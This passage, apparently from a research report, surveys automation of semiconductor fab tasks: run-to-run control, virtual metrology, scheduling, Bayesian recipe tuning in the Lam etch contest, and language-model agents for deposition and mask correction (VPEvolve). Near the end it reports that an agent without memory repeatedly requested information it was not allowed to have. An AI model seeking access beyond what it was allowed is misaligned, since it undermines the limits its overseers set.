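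The most widely used version relies on an exponentially weighted moving average, in which older measurements count for less and less. Suppose a machine deposits a film, and the controller can change only how long it does so. The model is

y = a + b·u

where y is the thickness in nanometres, u is the time in seconds, b is the growth rate, and a is an offset for whatever the machine currently adds or loses. Engineers work out b from experiments beforehand. After each run the controller updates the offset:

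a_new = λ(y − b·u) + (1 − λ)a_old

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest run counts. The controller then chooses the next time so that the model predicts the target thickness T:

u = (T − a_new)/b

With a target of 100 nm and a growth rate of 2 nm per second, the first run lasts 50 seconds, but the film comes out at 104 nm. If the old offset was 0 and λ is 0.5, the new offset is 0.5 × (104 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 = 2 nm, and the next run lasts (100 − 2)/2 = 49 seconds. If the machine adds 4 nm every time, the next films measure 102, 101 and 100.5 nm, so the error halves with each run. Setting λ to 1 would remove the whole error at once, but the controller would also react fully to every random error in the measurement.

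The controller always lags behind a steady drift. The lasting error is the drift per run divided by λ, so if the offset grows by 1 nm per run and λ is 0.5, the film ends up 2 nm too thick. Sachs therefore recommended the method only for processes without severe drift or large jumps. A later version adds a second average that tracks the drift.

Late measurements are a worse problem. In *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, Ai, Wong and Jang (2015) note that fabs mostly measure away from the machine, often slowly and inconsistently, and that operators sometimes skip measurements. By their equations, a controller with λ at 0.5 and immediate measurements stays stable as long as the true growth rate is less than four times the assumed one. A one-run delay in measurements lowers the limit to three times, and a two-run delay lowers it to about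 2.6. Beyond the limit, the corrections overshoot by more and more.

This controller stores one number and updates it after each run, without training data or a model of the chemistry. It works because engineers had already chosen the target, measured the growth rate and decided that time was the setting to change.

### Predictions, alarms and queues

Run-to-run control would work better if the fab measured every wafer, but the instruments are expensive and slow. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja, Jandial and colleagues, 2025) adds that measuring often destroys the wafer. Fabs therefore measure only a sample of wafers, after the most critical steps. Virtual metrology estimates the missing measurements from temperatures, pressures, gas flows and other signals that the machine already records. Early systems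 used standard statistical regression, and newer ones often use neural networks. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) describes a network that predicted film thickness on production wafers more accurately than the models it was compared with. The network also weights each signal, which helps an engineer see what may have caused an odd value.

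Such models go out of date because parts age, engineers adjust the process, and maintenance can change the readings overnight. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept one main model fixed and added two small correctors that update after every wafer. On later wafers from two production datasets, this beat the strongest rival method by 6.1 and 10.1 per cent, averaged over three measures of accuracy. Their test supplies the true value straight after each prediction, but on a running line it may come late and only for some wafers, so the correctors would have less data to update from.

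Fault detection began with limits on individual readings. In a control chart, an engineer calculates the normal range of a measurement and investigates anything outside it. This assumes that the process is otherwise stable, and Liu and colleagues add that the alarm typically comes too long after the process has shifted. Healthy sensors also trigger false alarms. If readings follow a bell curve and the limits are three standard deviations from the average, about 0.27 per cent of a healthy sensor's readings fall outside them. A chamber may have several hundred sensors, and checking 300 of them once per wafer would give about 0.8 false alarms per wafer. Engineers therefore need software that analyses many signals together, or at least ranks the alarms.

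Chipmakers have recently begun using AI agents, which are AI models that carry out several steps of work and use other software. The Korean news article *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) reports that Intel had used several agents for eight months to look after critical equipment. They found signs of trouble 30 per cent faster than before and in one case saved about $7.5 million a year, even though fabs had partly automated this task decades earlier.

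Automated scheduling is even older. *IBM Burlington's Logistics Management System* (Sullivan and Fordyce, 1990) describes an expert system, a program built on knowledge that people had written down, for directing the flow of wafers in real time. Between 1996 and 1999, Samsung introduced a system called SLIM in all its chip factories. It calculated a target time and a target amount of unfinished work for each step, and used rules of thumb to decide which lot should go next. *SLIM*, an account of the project, reports that the cycle time for memory chips fell from more than 80 days to less than 30. Because memory prices were falling, selling the chips sooner brought in an extra $1 billion.

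It has been hard to improve on such rules with learned schedulers. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The method reduced lateness by more than 10 per cent on two simplified public models of a fab. In a simulation based on a real fab with over a thousand machines, it reduced lateness by at most 4 per cent and raised output by at most 1 per cent. The hardest rules to beat were the real fab's, which experts had tuned separately for each group of machines. Fabs mostly use exact mathematical solvers for bottlenecks such as lithography, because even if a solver could plan a whole fab in a few hours, breakdowns and delays would make the plan obsolete within minutes.

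Most of the benefit of automating this task came from rules that people wrote, before general models were available. An extra 1 per cent of output may still be worth a lot to a fab.

### What makes a task easy to separate

A measurable target helps automation most. The drift controller needs only a measured thickness and a target to compare it with. The target is less clear when matching tools. One approach compares every machine with a "golden" reference machine, which Bharadwaja and colleagues say is difficult to obtain on a commercial line. They instead scored each machine by how far its sensor readings differed from those of its neighbours, and tested the scores against the spread of the same kind of data. Scores from the best simple method had a correlation above 0.95 with that spread. This is good evidence that the score picks out unusual machines, but weaker evidence that those machines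 make worse chips. The task at the far end of the table, deciding what the next process should achieve, has no target in advance because the task is to set one.

Trials need to be easy to repeat because software often needs many more attempts than an engineer does. A virtual metrology team can test its software on data from last year's wafers as often as it likes. Each trial of an etch recipe needs a new wafer, so the search for a good recipe has to use few trials. Testing a new order of steps takes months. Simulation can make trials easier only if it resembles the real process. In the scheduling results, for example, the same method looked much better on the simplified fabs than on the realistic one.

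Less of a fab's data is useful than its volume suggests. A deposition machine may record its signals ten times a second, but only a few of its wafers have their thickness measured. Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, add that good data are scarce, that companies rarely share them, and that the data shift whenever a chamber or a consumable part changes. They warn in particular that a classifier trained on artificial defect images may do well on a benchmark and then fail in production, because the artificial defects don't change with the process as real ones do. Companies may be starting to share more data. According to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026), Samsung has built a platform for sharing process data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, as groundwork for a fab without people.

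Side effects can make a local success misleading. A longer etch, for example, may clear a hole but thin the layer below. A task is easier to automate if its output affects little else, or if someone can express its effects on other steps as limits. Banad and Sharif point out that a language model may propose recipe steps that the fab's machines can't carry out. A fixed check can catch many such proposals, but it can't catch a harmful effect that nobody has thought of.

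Scheduling shows that a task doesn't need all four properties to be automated. Scheduling decisions have large side effects, since every lot that jumps a queue delays others. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) found that the effect on the whole fab typically becomes visible only over thousands of decisions, because chance dominates shorter periods. They had to reward their software partly for immediate results, such as less idle time, and partly for later changes in output and machine use. A separate filter blocked choices that broke hard rules, for example by letting wafers corrode. Their system improved output and utilisation in simulation. Yet IBM had automated much of this task by 1990 with written rules. This was probably possible because a mediocre decision usually wastes some time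 but seldom ruins a wafer, and because human schedulers couldn't foresee the side effects either.

These properties also come partly from earlier engineering, since people had to choose each target and build the instruments to check it. The number of easy tasks therefore depends on how much of the work people have already divided up.

### Where the division misleads

The count of automated tasks depends on how finely the work is divided. Suppose software does five of the fifteen tasks in the table, or 33 per cent, including drift correction. If drift correction is split into separate tasks for deposition, etching, lithography and polishing, software does eight of eighteen, or 44 per cent, although nothing in the fab has changed. Defect analysis could likewise count as one task or four, since *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) divides it among four AI agents, which describe the defect, suggest causes,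 judge its severity and propose a change of recipe.

Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them removes this problem, since splitting a task doesn't change the total. But it gives little weight to a task that takes few hours, even though that task may hold up everything else. How finely the work is divided also affects how hard it looks. "Running a fab" seems to need a general intelligence, but with enough patience one could describe much of it as steps like subtracting b·u from y, which clearly don't need one. A sensible place to stop dividing is where somebody already checks the result, because a failure would be visible there. However, the resulting list is biased toward the tasks that are easiest to automate, because those are the ones that have checks.

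A list of tasks also leaves out what people do between them. Job descriptions mention tuning recipes and classifying defects, but not noticing that a colleague's data look odd or deciding that a result is good enough to act on. The closest study of this gap, *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), covers scheduling in general, not only in fabs. It examines the whole path from stating a problem to releasing a schedule and recovering when it fails, and concludes that learning moves work and control around instead of simply replacing older methods. A model may produce a schedule in a second, but the fab can't use it until other software or a planner has repaired and checked it, so the model's running time is a poor measure of the time saved. The paper also warns that a company's use of such a system does not by itself show that the system releases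 decisions automatically.

Defect software fits this description. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) describes a system deployed in the production workflow of the company Amedac. It identifies the type of defect in a microscope image and maps its location. Yield engineers still decide what to do with the wafer, but the results help them decide quickly. Kaushik's agents take 48 seconds to write a report on a defect, compared with days or weeks for the full manual process. But the manual process includes confirming the failure and physically examining the chip, while the agents start from an existing image.

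This objection is strong against forecasts of how many engineers a fab will need. It is weaker against the claim that specialised software can do a given task, because some of the work between tasks can also be made into tasks, such as checking that a schedule breaks no rule. The work that still remains is likely to be harder to write down, and the people doing it may not have noticed that it was work.

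Tasks also change when software takes over neighbouring tasks. If a virtual metrology model estimates the thickness of every film, the run-to-run controller can correct each wafer instead of each lot. But every correction changes the relation between settings, sensor readings and thickness, and Choi and colleagues list process adjustments among the reasons such models become less accurate over time. If a fab trusts the estimates enough to measure fewer wafers, it also has fewer measurements to check them against.

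Control can also hide faults. Imagine that a worn valve makes each film a little thicker than the last. Without a controller, the thickness measurements would show this within a few runs. A controller keeps the films near 100 nm by shortening the deposition time from 50 seconds to 48 and then 46, so the machine looks nearly healthy to anyone who watches only the thickness. The fault detector therefore has to monitor the controller's corrections as well. Bharadwaja and colleagues describe a related problem in tool matching. Because of feedback loops inside the equipment, a change in the shape of a sensor's signal need not correspond to a change in the wafer.

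Maintenance may soon change in a similar way. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that this work still depends heavily on engineers and is expected to be the first job for Samsung's new fab robots. A maintenance plan for robots would have to specify things that a planner can now leave to an experienced technician.

A change made for one task can also help with another. Samsung's schedulers cut the time to make a memory chip from more than 80 days to less than 30. A yield engineer who had to wait for finished chips to find out whether a remedy worked could then try nearly three remedies in the time one used to take.

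## Tuning a manufacturing step to a fixed target

Recipe tuning has a clear target, but trials are so expensive that engineers can run very few. Engineers at Lam Research tested software on this problem and reported in 2023 that it did poorly unless a person did the first part of the work. Researchers have since tried several ways to replace that person.

### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

The software in the Lam experiment used Bayesian optimisation, a common method for finding good settings when trials are expensive. The method starts with a few trials spread over the allowed range. The software then fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute, to the results. The surrogate predicts the result of any untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The software uses a fixed rule, called an acquisition function, to choose the next trial based on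 both numbers. It adds the new result to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats the process until a recipe meets the target or the money runs out.

A popular surrogate is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Suppose the aim is to minimise the error in a hole's width. Before any trials, the model expects an error of 20 nm for every recipe, with a standard deviation of 8 nm. The first trial gives an error of 12 nm. If we ignore measurement noise, the new prediction μ for another recipe and its standard deviation σ are

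μ = 20 + r(12 − 20)

σ = 8√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation that the model assumes between the results of the two recipes. It is close to 1 for recipes that are nearly the same and close to 0 for very different ones. For a similar recipe with r = 0.9, the predicted error is 12.8 nm with a standard deviation of 3.5. For a very different one with r = 0.1, it is 19.2 nm with a standard deviation of 8.0.

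One acquisition function, the lower confidence bound, picks the recipe with the smallest value of μ − κσ, where κ sets the weight on uncertainty. If κ is 1, the similar recipe scores 9.3 and the different one 11.2, so the software stays close to what has worked. If κ is 2, the scores are 5.8 and 3.3, so it tries the different one. Another common function, expected improvement, picks the recipe with the largest average gain over the best result so far.

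The program uses no knowledge of plasma and could also tune a bread oven. This makes it easy to apply to a new step, but it also means that the program has nothing to guide its first trials. That matters more as the number of settings grows. Trying every combination of a low and a high value for each setting takes 16 trials with four settings and 2,048 with 11.

### The Lam Research contest

Kanarik and colleagues turned recipe tuning into a game. Real wafers and machines would have cost too much and varied too much for a fair contest, so they built a simulator of one plasma etch, which cuts a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film. Players chose 11 settings: the pressure, two powers, two settings for pulsing the plasma, five gas flows and the wafer temperature. For each recipe, they received six measurements and a cross-section image of the hole. To win, a recipe had to produce a hole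 2,250 to 2,750 nm deep and 190 to 210 nm wide, with nearly straight sides, while etching fast enough and leaving enough of the resist on top. A random recipe had about one chance in 33,000 of meeting all the requirements.

Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Whoever reached the target for the least money won.

The human players included six process engineers with doctorates in the physical sciences and three novices with no relevant experience. The three senior engineers had more than seven years of experience, and the three juniors had less than one. The engineers reasoned from what they knew about plasmas, and in 95 per cent of their recipes they changed only one or two settings. All six made quick progress at first, then slowed as they struggled to meet the last requirements without spoiling the others.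 Kanarik and colleagues call these stages rough tuning and fine-tuning. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. That pays for 84 recipes at the engineers' average of four per batch.

Kanarik and colleagues also tested three versions of Bayesian optimisation, with different surrogates and acquisition functions. Each version began with 32 recipes spread over the whole range, then chose one recipe at a time. Because chance affects the search, they ran each version 100 times, and stopped any run once it had cost as much as the best engineer's work. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less. Eleven of those used the version with a Gaussian process, two used another version, and none used the one with a simple linear surrogate. They let one run continue past the limit, and it reached the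 target at a cost of $739,000, which corresponds to between 350 and 400 recipes.

The rules put the software at a slight disadvantage. It proposed recipes one at a time, so each one after the first 32 cost $2,000, while the engineers paid $1,250 per recipe by ordering in batches of four. The software also did not use the pictures. But even at the engineers' price, the one long run would have cost more than $400,000, so these disadvantages explain only part of the gap.

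The main cause was a shortage of data. Software that learns to play Go can generate as many games as it needs at almost no cost, but each data point for tuning a manufacturing process costs money. Kanarik and colleagues call this the "little data" problem. They suggest that the algorithms wasted experiments searching a vast range of possible settings without prior knowledge, whereas the engineers used experience to decide where to start.

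### When to hand over

Kanarik and colleagues therefore had the best engineer start the job and the software finish it. They marked five points along the engineer's path, A to E, and gave the algorithms all the data the engineer had collected up to one of those points. The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting, but had no input after the handover.

Much of the help came from the narrower range. Inside it, a random recipe had a 0.27 per cent chance of meeting the target, about 90 times better than in the full range. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing inside this range would have reached the target at a lower cost than the engineer 13 per cent of the time. The best unaided algorithm did so slightly less often over the full range, so the expert's judgement about which settings to rule out helped more than any of the algorithms did alone.

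Software that took over at point A, the earliest, usually did worse than the engineer working alone. Depending on the algorithm, it beat the engineer's $105,000 in 20 to 43 per cent of runs. All three algorithms did best when they took over at point C, where the Gaussian process version had a median total cost of $52,000, including the engineer's share. Costs rose again after C, so a graph of total cost against the amount of expert data is V-shaped.

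Total cost falls along the left side of the V because more data helps the software, and rises along the right side because of what that data costs. If H is the amount the engineer has spent by the handover and R is the amount the software then needs to finish, handing over later saves money as long as the engineer's next $1,000 reduces R by more than $1,000. It does during rough tuning, because each recipe rules out large regions. In fine-tuning, the engineer's recipes still cost $1,000 each but give the software less information than recipes it would have picked itself. The settings interact strongly close to the target, so someone who changes one or two at a time has trouble improving one measurement without damaging another, while the software can change all 11 together.

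This is good evidence that the two stages require different abilities, but a laboratory couldn't count on saving $52,000. Kanarik and colleagues found point C by replaying the game hundreds of times, while an engineer with real wafers has to choose one moment to hand over to the software, without knowing which moment would cost least. The saving also depended on which person they paired with which algorithm. And the software started from the best of six engineers' attempts, so it benefited from any luck in that attempt.

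They expect the best moment to hand over to the software to vary with the job. With a looser target, the right side of the V might disappear, because there would be little fine-tuning to do. If engineers only need to retune a known process for another machine, the software could take over almost immediately. If there are more settings to tune, the handover should probably come later.

Another obstacle is that engineers in a real laboratory would be tempted to step in, because the software changed many settings at once without explanation and some of its exploratory recipes looked like deliberate sacrifices. Stepping in could raise the cost, but leaving the software alone isn't guaranteed to work either.

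Kanarik and colleagues thought in 2023 that human expertise would remain essential to the early stage "for the foreseeable future". They predicted that people could hand over to the software sooner if developers built knowledge of the field into its algorithms. But they expected the software would always need some new data near the target, where the interactions are strongest and general knowledge is least precise.

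### Substitutes for the engineer's first guesses

Model Feedback Learning, a method published in 2025, builds in knowledge by learning from earlier trials. It uses two neural networks. The first, the emulator, learns to imitate the machine from past recipes and their results. The second takes a desired result and produces a recipe. This second network first trains on the emulator, which requires only computing time, and then adjusts to results from the machine itself. The method reportedly met the six requirements of the Lam contest after five rounds on the machine.

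The five rounds don't include the data used to train the emulator. Both the data and the machine in this test were artificial, so nobody had to pay for wafers. In a real laboratory, the cost comparison depends on how much training data the emulator needs. At Lam's prices, five single recipes cost $10,000, which is $42,000 less than the combined total for the engineer and the algorithm. That difference would buy 41 training recipes in one batch. If the company had to run more than 41 recipes specially to train the emulator, the method would cost more. A company with years of records from similar etches might already have the data, in which case needing only five rounds would save money.

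The test also relied on the engineers for the ranges it allowed for the settings. These closely resemble the ranges that players in the Lam contest had chosen, and together they cover only about a thousandth of the full space, so much of the rough tuning was done before the method began. The simulated machine was also different from the one in the contest, so the result doesn't show that the method would beat Lam's engineers there.

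Language models offer another source of background knowledge, because their training text includes a great deal about plasmas, films and chemistry. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tune an etching simulator to match real wafers. The simulator models the Bosch process, which cuts deep trenches by alternately removing silicon and coating the walls with a protective polymer. It has eight internal parameters for the flow of particles onto the wafer, and these cannot be read off the machine's controls. The task was to find values that reproduced the depth and wall angle of 12 real samples.

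In each round the software tried six sets of values. Three came from the language model, which received the current errors and briefly explained each suggestion. One was a random change, and two came from a statistical model trained on earlier simulations. The statistical model was unreliable until it had 36 results, so random changes replaced its suggestions in the first three of the ten rounds. Jia and colleagues also ran the search without some of these sources to see what each added. They combined the depth and angle errors into one number, which equals 1 when the depth is off by 10 per cent and the angle by 2 degrees.

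| Source of new values | Error after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Random changes only | 1.858 |
| Random changes and statistical model | 0.974 |
| Random changes and language model | 0.772 |
| All three | 0.400 |

The language model helped early and the statistical model helped later, much like the engineer and the algorithm at Lam. This comparison used one recipe and one random seed, so the difference between 0.772 and 0.974 could be luck. The gap between random changes and the full method is probably too big to be luck. The tuned simulator's average error in depth was about 2.5 per cent on eight samples it had not been fitted to, compared with 85 per cent before tuning.

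It is hard to tell how much of the judgement came from the language model, because its instructions already contained rules of the kind a process engineer would give a trainee, such as increasing the etching flows or reducing the protection if the simulated trench is too shallow. Four language models reached similar final errors, between 0.33 and 0.40, which suggests that the task needed no unusual ability or that the instructions supplied much of the judgement.

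Calibration still required real data, but only a little. With six real samples to fit, the error on new ones averaged 1.46. With ten, it fell to 0.38, and further samples made little difference. The calibrated values apply to only one recipe, so Jia and colleagues had to repeat the calibration for a second. The calibrated model predicts what happens when the trench opening or the number of cycles changes, but not which gas flows an engineer should try next.

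Language models have also chosen machine settings directly, on an easier process. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two models from 2025, on simulated atomic layer deposition. This process exposes the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts only until it has filled the surface, so beyond some point a longer dose adds nothing. The agent had to find two dose times that were short but still gave nearly the maximum growth. In the simplest version of the simulation, the growth per cycle is

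G = G₀(1 − e^(−k₁t₁))(1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

where G₀ is the maximum, t₁ and t₂ are the dose times, and k₁ and k₂ are the speeds of the two reactions. If the speeds are 5 and 4 per second, doses of 0.2 seconds give 42 per cent of the maximum and doses of 2 seconds give more than 99.9 per cent.

The agents received a short explanation of the process and a first guess of either 0.2 or 2 seconds, but no earlier data and no optimisation software. They needed about 5 to 26 trials on average, depending on the process, the model and the guess, and they reported success in all but one of 200 runs. Yanguas-Gil read their reasoning and found it sound. But some of the reported successes were not very good. On the process with two slow reactions, the GPT-5 agents that started from 0.2 seconds stopped at 86 per cent of the maximum growth on average, while those that started from 2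 seconds reached 99 per cent. The chosen times also varied a lot between identical runs, in one case by more than 30 per cent of the average.

These agents had the opposite weakness to the unaided algorithms at Lam. They started with the right kind of curve and roughly the right region to search, but their final tuning was careless. This shows that a general model can make sensible first choices for a process it has no measurements of. It doesn't prove that a language model could replace the expert in the Lam contest, because a search over two settings with a smooth curve is much easier than one over 11 settings with six requirements.

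Several newer methods try to combine the two strengths. In *LABO* (2026), a language model uses published knowledge and physical limits to predict the results of many untried settings, which is far cheaper than running them. A statistical model learns how far those predictions differ from real measurements, and the software requests a real experiment where the language model seems unreliable. Such methods differ in how much control they give the language model. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that in an earlier system, LLAMBO, the language model supplied starting points and candidates, while a standard acquisition function still made every final choice. This cautious arrangement is probably sensible when a bad suggestion wastes a wafer.

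### A search on real equipment

All of these searches ran on simulators. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) let Bayesian optimisation control a real machine at the Japanese company NTT. The machine grows thin films by sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and onto a wafer. The films were gallium oxide, a semiconductor of interest for power electronics. The software could change the temperature, the power and the flows of argon and oxygen.

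After each run, an optical instrument measured how sharply the film began to absorb light as the light's energy increased. A more gradual rise in absorption means a more disordered film, and the software tried to minimise the width of this rise, called the Urbach energy. People chose the first seven runs, which varied only the temperature, and the software chose the next 59. It reached its best value, 182 millielectronvolts (meV), on run 56. The best published figure for a sputtered film of this material had been 280 meV. A repeat with the same settings confirmed the result, giving 184 meV.

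Here the software succeeded without an expert to do the rough tuning. This is consistent with the Lam result because the problem was easier. The software had four settings to explore instead of 11 and one number to improve instead of six requirements to meet together, and people had given it a reasonable starting recipe. The Lam contest shows that software without background knowledge fails when the number of possible recipes is large compared with the budget, and 66 runs cover four settings much more thoroughly than they would cover 11.

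Wakabayashi and colleagues then reversed Lam's order by having a person take over from the machine. They trained another statistical model on the 66 results to see how the settings combined. Most of the effects added up, and only temperature and oxygen interacted noticeably. This suggested a rule to tune the four settings one at a time, then adjust temperature and oxygen together. The model was not very accurate, explaining only about 43 per cent of the variation in data held back from its training. Still, a human experimenter who followed the rule without optimisation software matched the machine's best value after 65 runs and got down to 163 meV after 85.

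The experimenter used a rule extracted from the software's own data and made more runs than the software did, so this result doesn't show that people are better at fine-tuning. The difference from the Lam etch probably comes from the process. Changing one setting at a time works well if the settings' effects add up and badly if they depend on one another. Which person or program is best suited to finish the job therefore depends on how the settings interact, and nobody knows that at the beginning.

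In the study, the automated system saved time mainly by running trials faster. It completed seven or eight runs a day, compared with about three by hand, and reached 182 meV in roughly 8 working days instead of 22. Choosing the trials better saved little, since the software needed 56 runs and the rule-guided person 65. People still loaded the wafers, up to five at a time, and carried each finished film to the optical instrument. They could judge each film the same day, whereas a recipe's effect on yield in a fab may take months to appear.

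### Two tasks under one name

Tuning a recipe involved two tasks, rough tuning and fine-tuning, which looked like one because the same engineer did both. In 2023, AI software with no built-in knowledge of chips could do the fine-tuning more cheaply than a senior engineer, because fine-tuning needed only statistics. The software lacked the background knowledge that rough tuning needed.

The second half of the job was therefore automated first, by a specialised method older than language models. The first half is now being automated by other means, and here a general model has an obvious advantage, since it brings knowledge of many processes without anyone having to collect data on each. The evidence for this half is weaker. Language models have helped to fit a simulator and have found two dose times, but neither task is as hard as starting a new etch with 11 settings. Still, Lam's result applies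 only to software that started from nothing, so it is not good evidence that the first half requires a person.

Which stage a company automates first also affects how much it gains. If software does only the fine-tuning, each recipe costs less, but every new recipe still has to wait for an expert to start it. Software that could also start recipes would remove that wait, and a company might want it even if its first guesses were no better than a junior engineer's.

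## Writing new correction rules and finding the causes of defects

Every method for tuning a recipe started from a list of settings and the range allowed for each. In the Lam contest, somebody had chosen 11 settings and their ranges before the players picked values. Engineers do much of a fab's engineering work without such a list. An engineer correcting a mask may have to write a rule that nobody has written before, and an engineer investigating a defect has to think of a possible cause before anyone can test it.

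Bayesian optimisation is poorly suited to this work because it predicts how well an untried recipe will work from the results of similar recipes. Suppose an engineer adds the rule "where a line ends within 80 nm of another line, move the end outward by 4 nm". The rule introduces two numbers, a distance and a displacement, that had no value in any earlier trial. Software could search for the best values of both, but only after somebody had noticed that line ends were the problem. Listing every possible rule in advance isn't practical, since a rule can refer to any arrangement of shapes.

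Turning a known rule into code is a different problem, and probably an easier one. A chip design must obey many geometric limits, such as the minimum gap between two wires, before it goes to the fab, and engineers rewrite the software that checks these limits for every new node. *Rule2DRC* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can do this rewriting, using 310 rules from an openly published process and 690 synthetic ones. It also introduces an agent that is given a rule, writes several versions of a checking script, creates layouts on which the versions give different results, and uses those differences to choose the best version.

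### How a mask recipe grows

Optical proximity correction (OPC) deliberately distorts the shapes on a mask so that the intended pattern prints correctly on the wafer. Light spreads as it passes through small openings, so corners print round, line ends print short, and a line's width depends on the shapes next to it. OPC software cuts each shape's outline into short fragments and moves them in or out until a model of the optics predicts the right print. It can also add assist features, which are thin extra shapes that help the main shapes print consistently but should not print themselves.

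The usual measure of success is edge placement error, the distance between where an edge should be and where it prints:

EPE = (q − p)·n

Here p is a point on the intended edge, q is the matching point on the printed edge, and n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the edge. If n points out of the shape and the right-hand edge of a wire prints at 94 nm instead of 100 nm, the error is −6 nm and the wire is too narrow. The worst error matters more than the average, because one broken wire can ruin a chip. Engineers also check how far the edges move when the focus or the light dose is slightly off.

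An OPC recipe tells the software how to make its corrections. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *VPEvolve* that the general settings may take only a few dozen lines, while rules for particular patterns take thousands or tens of thousands. These rules accumulate because engineers add each one to fix a hotspot, a place where a simulation or a test chip reveals a large error. An engineer studies the shapes around the hotspot, writes a rule that recognises similar places, and specifies a correction, which the software then applies wherever the pattern recurs. The new rule may therefore act in places the engineer never looked at, where it can clash with an older rule or produce a shape that the mask shop can't make. Removing an old rule is also risky, because the reasons for it are scattered across code, test logs and engineers' memories.

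### One trial of VPEvolve

The VPEvolve system does this job with a general language model. Li and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, without retraining it. They built a harness around it, which is software that gives a model tools, documents, memory and measured feedback.

At the start of each trial, the model receives the current recipe, the location and size of the remaining errors, records of earlier trials, manuals for the OPC software, and any stored lessons that seem relevant. It then chooses one of three moves. A global edit changes settings that affect the whole layout. A local rule shifts selected fragments of the mask near one hotspot. A diagnostic trial makes a controlled change mainly to test an idea about the error's cause.

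A conventional program checks that the edit uses permitted commands and stays within limits on how far an edge may move. Then Calibre, a commercial package from Siemens, corrects the mask and simulates the print. The harness keeps the new recipe only if it improves the result without breaking any quality limit, and otherwise restores the old one.

The same model then interprets the result in a separate step. The most useful distinction is between an edit that did nothing and one that repaired its target but left another hotspot as the worst. Both leave the maximum error almost unchanged, but only the first is a reason to abandon the idea. In a further step, the model revises the stored lessons, each of which records an action, the conditions under which it worked, the trials that support it and any counterexamples. The model may also propose up to two experiments, each with a predicted effect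 and a result that would prove the explanation wrong. A program checks that the trials cited in a lesson took place, but the model alone judges what they mean.

### What the model added and what the harness added

Li and colleagues tested the system on 20 windows cut from computer-generated chip layouts, each with a scored area 10 micrometres square. Ten came from the polysilicon layer, which forms the transistors' gates, and ten from the lowest layer of metal wiring. Each method had ten trials per window to reduce the maximum error without raising the average error or the sensitivity to focus and dose by more than 2 per cent.

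The table gives the maximum error in each window, averaged over the ten windows of a layer. Every row except the starting recipe and Bayesian optimisation used the same language model.

| Method | Polysilicon (nm) | Metal (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.294 | 22.052 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.909 | 21.773 |
| Model with a simpler harness and fixed guidance | 17.583 | 19.875 |
| Model with tools but no stored lessons | 17.271 | 19.609 |
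| Model alternating between reasoning and tool use (ReAct) | 16.501 | 17.775 |
| VPEvolve without memory of earlier trials | 8.082 | 16.121 |
| Full VPEvolve | 5.361 | 15.692 |

Access to the OPC software was not enough. With the same editing tools and number of trials, the model on its own removed about 1 nm of error on the polysilicon layer, while VPEvolve removed about 13 nm.

Memory explains only a small part of that difference. VPEvolve without memory achieved 79 per cent of the full system's improvement on polysilicon and 93 per cent on metal. On polysilicon, the full system's median error had fallen to 8.42 nm after one trial, before it had stored any lessons. Most of the improvement on that layer must therefore have come from what the model started with, much as an engineer at Lam used background knowledge to do most of the rough tuning.

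It is harder to tell which part of the starting material was responsible for the result. Li and colleagues describe both the simpler harness and the version without memory as agents with fixed guidance and no accumulated lessons, yet their errors on polysilicon were 17.6 and 8.1 nm respectively. Most likely, VPEvolve's guidance and layout analysis were much better than the simpler harness's. If so, the people who wrote the guidance deserve a lot of the credit. Li and colleagues did not test an ordinary program that followed the same guidance without a language model, so it is uncertain how much the model contributed.

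Changing the model made less difference than changing the harness. With six other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, the error was between 7.7 and 10.3 nm on polysilicon and between 16.7 and 17.4 nm on metal. None of the six did as well as the small Qwen model. But they were mostly their developers' cheaper models, and Li and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in two of them and set it low in two more. We therefore can't infer from this comparison how the strongest models would do.

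Removing single parts of the learning process made the results slightly worse, by 0.1 to 0.9 nm on polysilicon and 0.5 to 0.6 nm on metal. Each method had only one run per window, so some of these differences may be chance. A longer test, of 100 trials on one metal window, gave stronger evidence for keeping the memory. The version without memory repeatedly requested information it was not allowed to have and stopped after 57 trials with an error of 13.3 nm. The full system's error was 12.5 nm by then and 10.9 nm by the end.

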